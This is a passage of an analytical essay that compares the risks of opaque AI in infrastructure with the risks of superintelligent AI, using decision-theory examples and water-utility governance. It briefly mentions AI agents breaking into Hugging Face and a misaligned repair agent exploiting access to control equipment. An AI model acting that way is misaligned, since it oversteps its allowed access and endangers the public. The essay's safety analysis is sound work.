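Flaws in cryptography could reach further. Banks and utilities use it to keep messages secret and to check that a payment or command is genuine. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two advances that affected no system in use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, and that they had promptly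 told the US government.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they have also restricted access to the research. Utilities will probably take longer, because some industrial controllers stay in service for decades and engineers may be able to update them only during a planned shutdown.

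Before that announcement, a week of conflicting warnings had rattled financial markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). This is the kind of reaction Jedlička has in mind, since nobody had to exploit the weaknesses to cause it. Even the government's position was unclear. News reports said the National Security Agency had asked AI companies to pause their research on breaking codes, but the agency disputes this, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

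Neither discovery required superintelligence. The models found existing flaws, and defenders can use the same ability to repair them. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and water treatment plants (beSpacific, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The companies also credited AI with giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some signatories sell the AI involved, but the attempts to exploit the PHP flaws two months later suggest that the warning was reasonable.

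Analysts should therefore assume the same rate of AI progress when forecasting both threats, because using different rates would bias the comparison. If they assume rapid progress when estimating the danger from superintelligence, they should also expect better attacks on infrastructure and better defences.

### Safeguards that help with both, and safeguards that conflict

Some safeguards work wherever a dangerous command comes from. A fixed limit on how many breakers can open within a minute could stop a faulty model or a criminal, and could at least block that route for a superintelligent system. Staff who regularly practise manual control can help after any kind of failure. Strict limits on what AI agents can access would reduce the danger from stolen logins and from agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in July.

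Research on explaining models should help with both threats as well, though it will do less for infrastructure while it concentrates on language models.

Other safeguards reduce one danger but increase the other. If governments slow the development of frontier AI, researchers gain time to make it safe, but defenders wait longer for tools that find flaws. That delay matters less if attackers have to wait too. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American companies are not the only ones doing frontier AI research, so a slowdown only in America might hold back defenders more than attackers. Restricting access to the best hacking models raises a similar problem, because it could keep them from small water utilities as well as from criminals.

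Automatic software repair is an especially difficult case. Attackers can use a flaw within days, so a utility has good reason to let an AI agent install repairs without waiting for approval. But the agent would then need access to control equipment, which a misaligned system could exploit. If many utilities used the same agent, one bad repair could also disable them all, as a CrowdStrike update disabled many Windows computers. A sensible but slower compromise is to let the agent find flaws and write repairs, while engineers test them on a copy of the equipment and install them, so that the agent has no access to the real controls.

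A regulator might even be tempted to leave infrastructure poorly protected, hoping an accident would build support for banning more dangerous AI. Vredenburgh objects that this would use the victims merely as a means to protect others. It would also be a gamble, because the accident would have to be bad enough to cause a ban without being a catastrophe itself.

### Whether warnings about extinction distract people

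The threats could also compete for attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

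In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18. In the third experiment, the increases were 0.25 and 0.12, though the 0.12 increase could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they ran.

The main sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The larger third experiment instead found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

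This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about power grids, because the immediate harms studied were problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The study also did not test effects on budgets or legislation. People can easily worry about two things at once, but a legislature may have time for only one AI bill, and money spent on one threat can't be spent on the other. The main results cover ratings people gave after reading headlines once, not what officials do after years of news coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

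*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this result with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. Both could be right, since institutions might behave differently from individuals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the distraction argument, including the claim that talk of extinction increased investment in AI. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

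Warnings about extinction may not be an effective way to get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, while risks to jobs and children were the most effective. Fear of extinction is therefore less likely to crowd out voters' other worries, although a minister may listen more to a few famous scientists than to voters.

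A better test would compare what governments spent on infrastructure security, or which laws they passed, when extinction was prominent in the news and when it was not. It would have to allow for progress in AI, which increases interest in both threats. It should also check whether infrastructure failures distract from superintelligence. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite concerns that COVID-19 drew attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation, and a long blackout could draw attention away from superintelligence in the same way.

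## Ranking the threats under different decision rules

A legislature with time for only one AI bill needs a rule for ranking the two threats based on their probabilities and death tolls. The usual rule is to compare expected losses, but regulators and philosophers also use others.

All the decision rules in this section use the same example, with illustrative inputs. Each year, opaque infrastructure AI has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people and a 0.1% chance of killing 1 million. Superintelligent AI has a probability p of killing all 8 billion people within ten years. The infrastructure death tolls are deliberately high. A million deaths is nearly four times the top of the range for an extreme blackout.

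### Expected deaths

The expected number of infrastructure deaths in a year is

0.01 × 10,000 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,100

which makes 11,000 in ten years. Superintelligent AI has p × 8 billion expected deaths over the same period. The two figures are equal when p is 11,000 divided by 8 billion, or about 1 in 730,000. This is the break-even probability. If p is higher, superintelligent AI is the greater threat by this rule, and if it is lower, opaque infrastructure AI is.

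The table changes the inputs and gives the ranking for two values of p.

| Change to the example | Infrastructure deaths in ten years | Break-even p | Greater threat if p is 1 in 100,000 | Greater threat if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,000 | 1 in 730,000 | Superintelligence | Superintelligence |
| No million-death failure | 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | Superintelligence | Superintelligence |
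| Both infrastructure failures ten times as likely | 110,000 | 1 in 73,000 | Infrastructure | Superintelligence |
| Worst infrastructure failure kills 100 million | 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | Infrastructure | Superintelligence |
| Superintelligence kills 800 million | 11,000 | 1 in 73,000 | Infrastructure | Superintelligence |
| A country of 50 million, which suffers all the infrastructure deaths, counts only its own people | 11,000 | 1 in 4,500 | Infrastructure | Superintelligence |
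| Failures ten times as likely, the worst kills 100 million, and superintelligence kills 800 million | 10 million | 1 in 80 | Infrastructure | Infrastructure |

Several single changes would each reverse the ranking for someone who puts p at 1 in 100,000, but at 1% only the last row's combination of three large changes reverses it.

Few published estimates are close to the break-even probability. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project gave a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly over that period, this is about 1 in 6,400 per decade, more than 100 times the break-even figure. Even an analyst who doubts the whole argument for catastrophe, and sees a 99% chance that the danger is zero and a 1% chance that it is 1%, has an average p of 1 in 10,000. That is still about 70 times too high for infrastructure to rank first.

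The best argument for comparing expected deaths is that a government that follows this rule across many separate decisions will, on average, lose the fewest lives. That argument is weaker for extinction, which can happen only once. The rule also seems to make it too easy for extinction scenarios to rank first. If someone describes a way for everybody to die and persuades an analyst to give it a chance of one in 100,000, the rule ranks it above a type of failure expected to kill 1,100 people a year.

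### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, which comes to about 10¹⁶ lives. On that assumption, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that such figures are far too high. To reach 10¹⁶ lives, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. By Thorstad's formula, even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires an extinction risk of only about two in a million per century. Many people who make these calculations put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. People alive today may be able to reduce the risk in their own century, but they have little control over the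 risk in the distant future.

Calculations of this kind also tend to ignore background risk, meaning all the other things that could end humanity. If each century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, the expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) / r

At an r of 20%, the future is worth four centuries like this one, while at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. Thorstad points out that people who argue that the world is extremely dangerous are therefore implying that saving it from any one danger is worth less, because something else would probably destroy it soon afterwards. John Sotos's argument about superintelligence relied on a similar limit.

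The last mistake on Thorstad's list is to confuse how many people the Earth could support with how many will be born. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and Thorstad cites one projection of only 20 to 30 billion future births in total, even if no catastrophe wipes humanity out.

These assumptions give very different break-even probabilities when future lives are added to the 8 billion.

| Future lives lost through extinction | Break-even p |
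|---|---|
| None counted | 1 in 730,000 |
| 30 billion, from falling birth rates | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 40 billion, from 10 billion lives a century and a 20% risk per century | 1 in 4.4 million |
| 1 trillion, from the same population and a 1% risk | 1 in 92 million |
| 10¹⁶, from Bostrom's scenario | 1 in 900 billion |

Thorstad's corrections remove most of the astronomical value, but they do not put infrastructure first. Even if no future lives are counted, superintelligent AI ranks first at any p above 1 in 730,000, and every row that includes future lives lowers that threshold.

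The table assumes that the population recovers after an infrastructure disaster. If survivors don't have more children to replace the descendants the dead would have had, a disaster that kills 1 million people also removes a proportional share of future generations. The losses on both sides of the comparison then grow by the same factor, and the break-even probability returns to 1 in 730,000. Thorstad cites work suggesting that wars and famines could change the number of future people by as much as a tenth or a hundredth of what extinction would.

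*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on a discussion forum, argues against a constant risk r because most of the danger from superintelligence would come around the time it arrives. If humanity survived that period, a safe system might then protect people from other dangers. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would leave less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which the reply rejects as much too pessimistic. It estimates a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

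That would make the expected number of lives enormous again, since a 5% chance of 10¹⁶ lives is 500 trillion in expectation. But when a reader asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the answer was "Just my subjective judgement." Thorstad accepts that the case for astronomical value would hold if a short period of danger were followed by lasting safety, but he thinks the evidence for this "time of perils" hypothesis is poor. The reply seems right that the risk from superintelligence would not stay constant, but it gives much less reason to think that all the other risks would fall to nearly zero and stay there for a million years.

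The dispute may matter less to a government than it seems. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) gives future generations no weight and still justifies spending large amounts. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

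Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to create a trillion happy lives in return. You think there is a one in a billion chance that the promise is true. The expected gain is a thousand happy lives, so if you go by expected value, you should hand over the wallet. If you think the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging.

The willingness to pay is called "fanaticism". *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) gives a version for threats, in which for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. A natural defence against fanaticism is to treat any probability below some cut-off as zero.

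In the worked example, a cut-off of one in a million does not change the ranking, because infrastructure already ranks first when p is that low. A cut-off of 1 in 10,000 puts infrastructure first for every p below 1 in 10,000, including values 70 times the break-even probability.

The result depends on the length of the period analysed, even though the danger is the same. With a cut-off of 1 in 500, an analyst who works year by year ignores the million-death infrastructure failure, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, and expects 100 deaths a year instead of 1,100. An analyst who works in decades counts it, because the chance over ten years is about 1%. The same applies to superintelligent AI with a p of 1%, which is about 1 in 1,000 per year.

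*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that choosing a cut-off is only part of the problem. It imagines a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade, and so does each one after it, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

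Each trade looks sensible on its own, but making all of them looks mad. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory leads to one of three unattractive conclusions. Under a reckless theory, the whole series is acceptable, so it is worth giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast. Under a timid theory, one of the trades is wrong, so at some point even an unlimited improvement doesn't justify a tiny extra risk. The third conclusion is that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

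Timidity also has odd results. Its simplest form puts an upper limit on how much value there can be. The worth of saving another million people then depends on how close the universe already is to that limit, so a regulator might have to find out how many people lived happily in ancient civilisations before deciding about a power grid. Giving each theory some weight doesn't settle the matter either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if people handle their uncertainty about which theory is right by maximising expected value, giving any weight to a reckless theory makes them reckless too.

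Someone comparing these two threats can avoid most of this problem. The devil's trades work because the prize can grow forever, but if the analyst counts only people alive today, the loss can't exceed 8 billion deaths. A superintelligence scenario with a probability below 1 in 730,000 then can't outrank the infrastructure failures in the example. Fanaticism becomes a danger again only if the analyst counts very large future populations. Even then, a probability cut-off may not settle the comparison. *Summary*, a forum post about a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, reports her argument that ignoring tiny probabilities does not by itself defeat the case for caring about the far future.

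The probability p may not be tiny. A 1% chance of dying in the next decade is a risk most people would pay to avoid, and even the sceptics' estimate of 1 in 6,400 is well above the levels that safety regulators dismiss as trivial. The tiny probabilities in the argument are mainly the changes in p that individual programmes might make. For example, a grant of a few million dollars might change p by one in a billion.

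### Limits from industrial safety

Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear power stations usually check each danger against a limit rather than compare it with other dangers. The best-known system, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. A company may run a risk in the middle region if it keeps that risk as low as reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable" and usually need no further action. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, still bases its decisions on this framework.

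For a member of the public, the top region begins at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and the bottom region lies below one in a million. If all the infrastructure deaths in the example occurred in one country of 50 million people, each person would have about a 1 in 45,000 chance of dying from this cause in a year, which is in the middle region. If p is 1%, superintelligent AI gives everyone about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, ten times the threshold for the top region. This risk remains unacceptable until p falls to 0.1%.

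Unlike adding up expected deaths, a limit like this protects people from bearing a large risk so that others can benefit. It also gives a company a fixed target. But HSE designed it for someone who lives near a factory, and it gives odd results when everyone might die at once. At a p of 1 in 100,000, each person's yearly risk is one in a million, which is the boundary of "broadly acceptable". Yet the event would kill everyone, and its expected toll is 80,000 people, several times that of the infrastructure failures.

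HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people. An accident at a single industrial site that kills 50 or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, extends this to other death tolls by making the permitted frequency fall in proportion as the toll rises:

permitted frequency per year = 0.01 / number of deaths

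For 1 million deaths, the limit would be 1 in 100 million per year, and the infrastructure failure in the example exceeds it by a factor of 100,000. For 8 billion deaths, the limit would be 1 in 800 billion per year, and superintelligent AI with a p of 1% exceeds it by a factor of about 800 million. Both threats are intolerable, so the limit alone doesn't rank them. If we rank them by how far they exceed their limits, superintelligent AI comes first at any p above roughly 1 in 800,000. This is close to the earlier break-even probability because measuring threats against a limit that falls in proportion to the number of deaths amounts to comparing their expected losses.

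Those last figures deserve little weight. HSE based its 50-death limit on what ministers had been willing to tolerate around the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and warned that the limit might not be appropriate even for a dam burst. A national grid failure resembles an accident at a chemical works even less than a dam burst does, and human extinction resembles one least of all.

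The middle region is more useful for infrastructure. A company in that region must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The withdrawn guidance valued a life at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that companies close to the upper limit should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. A programme that halved the infrastructure risk in the example would save 5,500 expected lives over ten years. That would justify spending £9 billion at £1.65 million per life, and up to £91 billion at ten times that rate. Frontier developers could face the same test, but someone would first have to estimate how much a safety measure lowers p.

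### Avoiding the worst outcome

Another rule is to compare only the worst possible outcome of each threat, regardless of probability. In the example, those outcomes are 8 billion deaths from superintelligent AI and 1 million from opaque AI, so superintelligent AI ranks first however small p is.

People find this rule attractive when they do not trust any of the probabilities, and it is reasonable not to trust p. The rule also fits a common view that some outcomes are too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. HSE believes that society holds this view.

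HSE also says that when regulators plan for worst cases, the scenarios can bear little resemblance to reality, the public becomes alarmed for no good reason, and the precautions cost more than they are worth. A regulator who follows the rule strictly would have to put any imaginable route to extinction, even one that someone had just made up, ahead of every ordinary danger.

The rule may also fail to rank one threat above the other. On Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway, many smaller disruptions end in permanent collapse, which gives opaque infrastructure AI an extinction scenario too. If that pathway is possible at all, both threats have the same worst outcome and the rule gives a tie. The rule is even less useful for choosing what to fund. A safety programme might lower p from 1% to 0.5%, but extinction would still be possible, so the worst outcome is the same with or without the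 programme. Taken literally, the rule gives no reason to fund the programme, even to people who adopt the rule because they fear extinction.

### Keeping options open

The strongest reason to treat extinction differently from a very large number of deaths is that nobody can learn from it. This suggests prioritizing choices that people can still reverse.

Economists call the benefit of waiting for information "option value". Jones cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best when its harms are irreversible. A decision about whether to delay must also weigh the technology's benefits, which a ranking of threats leaves out. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth.

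Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligent AI would bring benefits worth as much as saving 100 million lives. Its p is either zero or 2%, and the two are equally likely. The average p is 1%, which means 80 million expected deaths, so building it now gives a net gain of 20 million lives. Suppose also that five years of research would reveal which p is correct, but the delay would reduce the benefits by a tenth. If p is zero, the government builds the system and gains the equivalent of 90 million lives. If p is 2%, the expected deaths are 160 million, so the government doesn't build it and gains nothing. The average gain from waiting is 45 million, more than twice the gain from building it now.

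All of that advantage comes from the research. If researchers learned nothing in those five years, the gain from building after the delay would be only 10 million, half of what it would have been at the start. Waiting is also worth less if a less careful company or country builds the system in the meantime, because refusing to build it then no longer prevents it from being built.

The rule applies to infrastructure as well. A utility that lets its staff forget how to run the network by hand loses an option that may take years to recover. Removing a model is easy only while the old equipment is still in place. Under this rule superintelligent AI usually ranks first, because extinction is the one mistake that is certainly permanent. But the rule is more useful for comparing decisions than threats, since a reversible experiment with a very capable model may deserve less worry than an irreversible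 contract for a mediocre one.

### Where the next unit of effort does most good

So far the rules have ranked the threats mostly by how bad they are. Someone with a budget wants to know what the money would change, and the answer can be different. The benefit of a programme is

size of the threat × fraction of it that the programme removes

With p at 1%, superintelligent AI would cause 80 million expected deaths over ten years, about 7,300 times as many as opaque infrastructure AI. The next dollar would still prevent more expected deaths if spent on infrastructure, provided the share of the risk it removed there was more than 7,300 times the share it could remove from superintelligent AI. This is quite possible for a water regulator, for example, who can order utilities to keep manual controls.

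The programme that halves the infrastructure risk saves 5,500 expected lives. A programme against superintelligence would save as many if it prevented 5,500 of the 80 million expected deaths. That means cutting the risk by about 0.007% of its value, which would lower p from 1% to about 0.99993%.

A serious research programme may well clear this very low bar, but nobody could tell if it had, so the bar is not the decisive argument for working on superintelligence that people often present it as. To detect a fall in risk from 1% to 0.99993% in an ordinary trial, with the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to watch more than 300 billion worlds in each group for ten years. Because they have only one world, the figure has to come from an argument about how the programme works, and no existing argument is precise enough to establish a 0.007% reduction.

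The direction of the effect is uncertain too. Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable, and a rule that slows a careful company may help a careless one. A small change in the estimated chance that a programme helps can therefore reverse the ranking. Suppose a programme has a 51% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1% of its value and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The average is a cut of 0.002%, or 1,600 expected lives, and infrastructure ranks first. If the chance of a cut is four percentage points higher, at 55%, the average cut is 0.01%, or 8,000 expected lives, and superintelligence ranks first.

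A low bar also fails to separate good programmes from bad ones, because a conference, a pamphlet and a major laboratory could all claim to have cut the risk by 0.007%. If about 15,000 projects each made that claim correctly, together they would have removed the whole risk. Funders can therefore test such claims by adding them up and seeing whether the total is believable.

Spending on superintelligence may still be worthwhile. If there were good reasons to think that a programme would cut the risk by 1% of its value, it would save 800,000 expected lives, about 145 times as many as the infrastructure programme. Those reasons might include a specific way for the danger to arise, a test showing that the programme blocks it, and an account of how the work could backfire. But an argument that multiplies a huge loss by a tiny, unexamined fraction should carry little weight.

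The infrastructure programme deserves the same suspicion. Of the 5,500 lives it is expected to save, 5,000 come from halving the chance of a failure that kills a million people, and no such failure has ever happened. Only 500 come from the smaller event, whose probability would also take thousands of years of records to measure directly. Infrastructure does have the advantage that engineers can test its parts. They can switch off a model on a quiet night, see whether the staff can run the network without it, and time the restart.

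Thorstad's analysis of a biosecurity proposal shows how much a programme's estimated value can depend on what the estimate leaves out. The proposal was to spend $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its value. In one of the original estimates, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Adding a 20% background risk per century raised the cost to $7,100 to $20,000. When Thorstad also assumed that the programme would lower the risk only in the present century, the cost rose to $35,000 to $100,000. By comparison, the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

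Jones's calculation has a similar weak point, its estimate of how effective spending would be. His rough formula multiplies the value of life, the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending, and gives an answer of at least 1.8% of GDP. The value of life comes from official figures, and the 1% risk is loosely based on expert surveys. Jones considers it plausible that spending 1% more would lower the probability of extinction by at least 0.01% of its value. If the true figure is a tenth of that, the answer falls to about 0.18% of GDP. Jones acknowledges this and tries a wide range of values in his full model, though none of them is based on an experiment. In that model, the cases against spending combine a low risk with ineffective methods.

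### Signs of a bad ranking

The easiest fault to find is a result that depends on one invented number. In the worked example, the million-death failure accounts for ten-elevenths of the infrastructure deaths, and its 0.1% probability was made up. An analyst can find such numbers by multiplying and dividing each input by ten and noting which changes reverse the ranking. If p is 1%, none of these changes reverses the ranking by expected deaths. Changing the fraction of risk removed, however, can reverse the ranking of programmes.

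Dividing 8 billion by 11,000 gives a break-even probability of 1 in 727,273, but neither threat is understood well enough to justify an estimate more precise than "somewhere around one in a million".

It is also a bad sign when someone chooses the decision rule after seeing the ranking. Someone who compares expected deaths, finds that infrastructure ranks as the lesser threat, and only then objects in principle to relying on small probabilities is picking a rule to fit a conclusion. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone analyses the risks, and a ranking is more believable if its author wrote the rule down at that stage.

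An analyst has not really compared the threats if no evidence about grids or AI models could change the ranking, as happens under a strict rule of avoiding the worst outcome. In a useful report, the analyst states what finding would reverse the ranking. The ranking by expected deaths would reverse if researchers convincingly showed that p is below one in a million, or found a way that infrastructure failures could kill hundreds of millions of people.

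The hardest fault to notice is a missing factor. Thorstad found three that respected authors had overlooked, each of which could change the answer at least tenfold, and concluded that there are probably others. That should also make people less sure of Thorstad's own figures. An analyst can ask someone who prefers the opposite ranking to look for missing factors.

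## Institutions for opaque AI in infrastructure

A water regulator can do little about superintelligent AI, but it can make sure the taps keep running when a utility's AI fails. Several organisations share that job, and each can easily assume another is doing it. The utility chooses what to install and runs it every day. The regulator can set conditions and, where the law allows, impose fines. The supplier knows most about the model and may be able to change it overnight. An insurer can charge a careless utility more or refuse to cover it, and an investigator can establish what went wrong after a failure.

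A hypothetical utility supplies 40 million litres of water a day to 200,000 people. Pumps lift the water into hilltop tanks that hold 20 million litres, and it flows down to customers. Because electricity is cheaper at night, a supplier offers an AI model that predicts the next day's demand and schedules the pumps to match. A bad schedule could let the tanks run dry, or start and stop pumps so abruptly that the pressure bursts a main. When pressure drops, dirty water can seep in through cracks in the pipes and make some customers ill.

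### Whether to use AI and what it may control

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to check first whether an established technology would meet their needs. If a utility spends $2 million a year on pumping, a model that cuts this by 10% would save $200,000, but a timer that fills the tanks every night might save $160,000. The model is then worth only $40,000 a year more than the timer, and the utility has to pay for testing, monitoring and drills out of that. The manager who buys the electricity will probably propose the model, since the savings go into that budget. The board should decide, because customers would bear most of the harm from a failure.

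The agencies also advise operators to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person in the loop. An employee who had to approve every pump start would soon approve them out of habit. It would be better for someone to review one schedule a day while a separate controller with fixed written rules keeps tank levels and pressure within safe limits. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) call this kind of arrangement "bounded autonomy". They describe four modes of human oversight and match them to infrastructure sectors by task complexity, level of risk and severity of consequences.

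The chief engineer can calculate one of those limits. The tanks need enough water to last until staff have taken over by hand:

minimum reserve = peak demand per hour × hours needed to take over

If customers use 2.5 million litres an hour at the busiest time and staff need three hours, the reserve is 7.5 million litres, or 37.5% of the tanks' capacity. The fixed controller should start the pumps whenever the water falls to that level, whatever the model has scheduled. If a drill shows that staff need five hours, the reserve rises to 62.5%. That leaves the model much less room to shift pumping to the night, so the utility saves less money. Managers who want the savings therefore have a reason to keep staff in practice.

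The controller should read the tank level from its own sensor. If it shared one with the model, a stuck gauge could give both the wrong level.

### Tests, drills and records

The agencies recommend testing a model on dedicated test equipment first, then on more realistic systems that include real controllers, and only then in live operation. The supplier can run these tests, but the utility should choose the conditions because it knows its own network. It might list 12 unusual conditions, such as a burst main, a large fire, a power cut or a holiday weekend in a heatwave. A simulation could cover all 66 pairs and all 220 groups of three of these conditions.

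Running the pumps by hand requires people who know how. CyberScoop reports that many water and power operators are already losing skilled workers to retirement. It says the guidance also encourages operators to train staff to challenge AI, for example by checking a model's temperature warning against readings on site. The utility should also hold drills at awkward times. With four shifts and two drills a year, each shift practises only once every two years.

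The agencies want timestamped logs of the model's inputs and outputs, with the AI logged under its own identity so that investigators can tell its actions from an employee's. The utility should also record which version of the model was running and whether anyone overrode it.

Some protections have to be in the contract, and a utility has the most bargaining power before it signs. According to the agencies, a supplier should tell customers if it discovers that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. It should also specify when the customer can switch AI features off, and the customer should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection.

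### Reporting a failure and restarting the model

If the pump model schedules too little water and the fixed controller takes over, no customers lose water. The utility may have no legal duty to report the incident, but a report would be valuable to every other utility with the same model. Aviation has a good way to collect such near misses. Since 1976, NASA has let American pilots and others report them confidentially, and it shares the lessons without naming anyone.

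CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, but say less about who may switch the AI back on. The energy manager will want the savings back and the supplier will want to keep a customer, so someone who gains from neither should decide. The chief engineer could approve a restart after a near miss, but if customers lost their water, the regulator should have to agree.

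Regulators have this power over aircraft. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, they grounded the plane worldwide. Twenty months later, after Boeing had changed the software, the American regulator let the plane fly again and required new training for pilots. The United States also has a separate crash investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, which cannot make rules for airlines and so has none of its own to defend. The country has no comparable body for water utilities, so an inquiry into the pump model would probably fall to the utility, the supplier and the regulator, any of which might be partly at fault.

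Unlike Boeing's engineers, who could explain their software, the utility may never learn why an opaque model went wrong. Whoever approves the restart should therefore check whether the fixed limits would contain the same mistake next time. For a month, the utility could also have the model only recommend schedules, which staff would compare with their own.

### What the law requires

Under its disclaimer, the agencies' guidance imposes no requirements and does not override existing legal duties. A regulator, an insurer or a customer's contract could still make parts of it compulsory. In the United States, a 2018 law already requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and certify an emergency plan every five years. Both the assessment and the plan could cover an AI model.

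The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties for AI in critical infrastructure do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

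Even then, the duties will cover less than one might expect. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* sets out three conditions from the European Commission's draft guidelines, all of which a system must meet to count as "high-risk":

- Its intended use is as a safety component, which means that it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
- It helps to run digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
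- The organisation that uses it is one that a government has formally designated as a "critical entity".

The pump scheduler would probably fail the first condition, since the Commission excludes tools that only optimise cost or performance. If it also had to keep pressure at a safe level, it would probably meet the condition. This distinction makes some sense because it encourages utilities to give the safety work to a separate controller, but it relies on that controller working.

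The exclusion is harder to defend for electricity. One of the European Commission's examples is a model that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but it does not class the model as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. It also excludes a model that forecasts electricity demand if separate systems handle safety. One of the clearest cases of the threat, an opaque model that misjudges demand in a heatwave and leaves a region without power, could therefore be exempt from these duties. The guidelines are still a draft, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission has promised the final version by the end of the year.

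McCann FitzGerald adds that a system already in use before December 2, 2027 stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply. This gives a utility a reason to install a model just before the deadline and then avoid improving it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk AI will have to monitor it, keep logs for at least six months, report risks and incidents, and assign competent people to oversee it. Six months is short for a water utility, because a fault that appears only in heatwaves may not return for a year.

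Suppliers will have 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone may have died, and two if it caused a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The two-day limit will seldom apply. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a disruption is irreversible if, for example, it requires rebuilding physical infrastructure or makes essential data unrecoverable (Taylor Wessing, 2025). A week without power that left the equipment intact might not qualify. The Commission would also leave most infrastructure incidents to existing laws such as NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which avoids reporting the same event twice (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). But a utility used to reporting hacks and computer crashes might not think to report a wrong output from a model that was working normally.

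### Stricter rules for banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has held European banks to tighter rules since January 2025. It covers all their computer services, including AI, without singling AI out. A bank must keep a register of its technology suppliers. Before it relies on a supplier for an important function, it must consider whether it could replace that supplier. It also needs an exit plan. It must notify its regulator of a major incident within 24 hours of noticing it.

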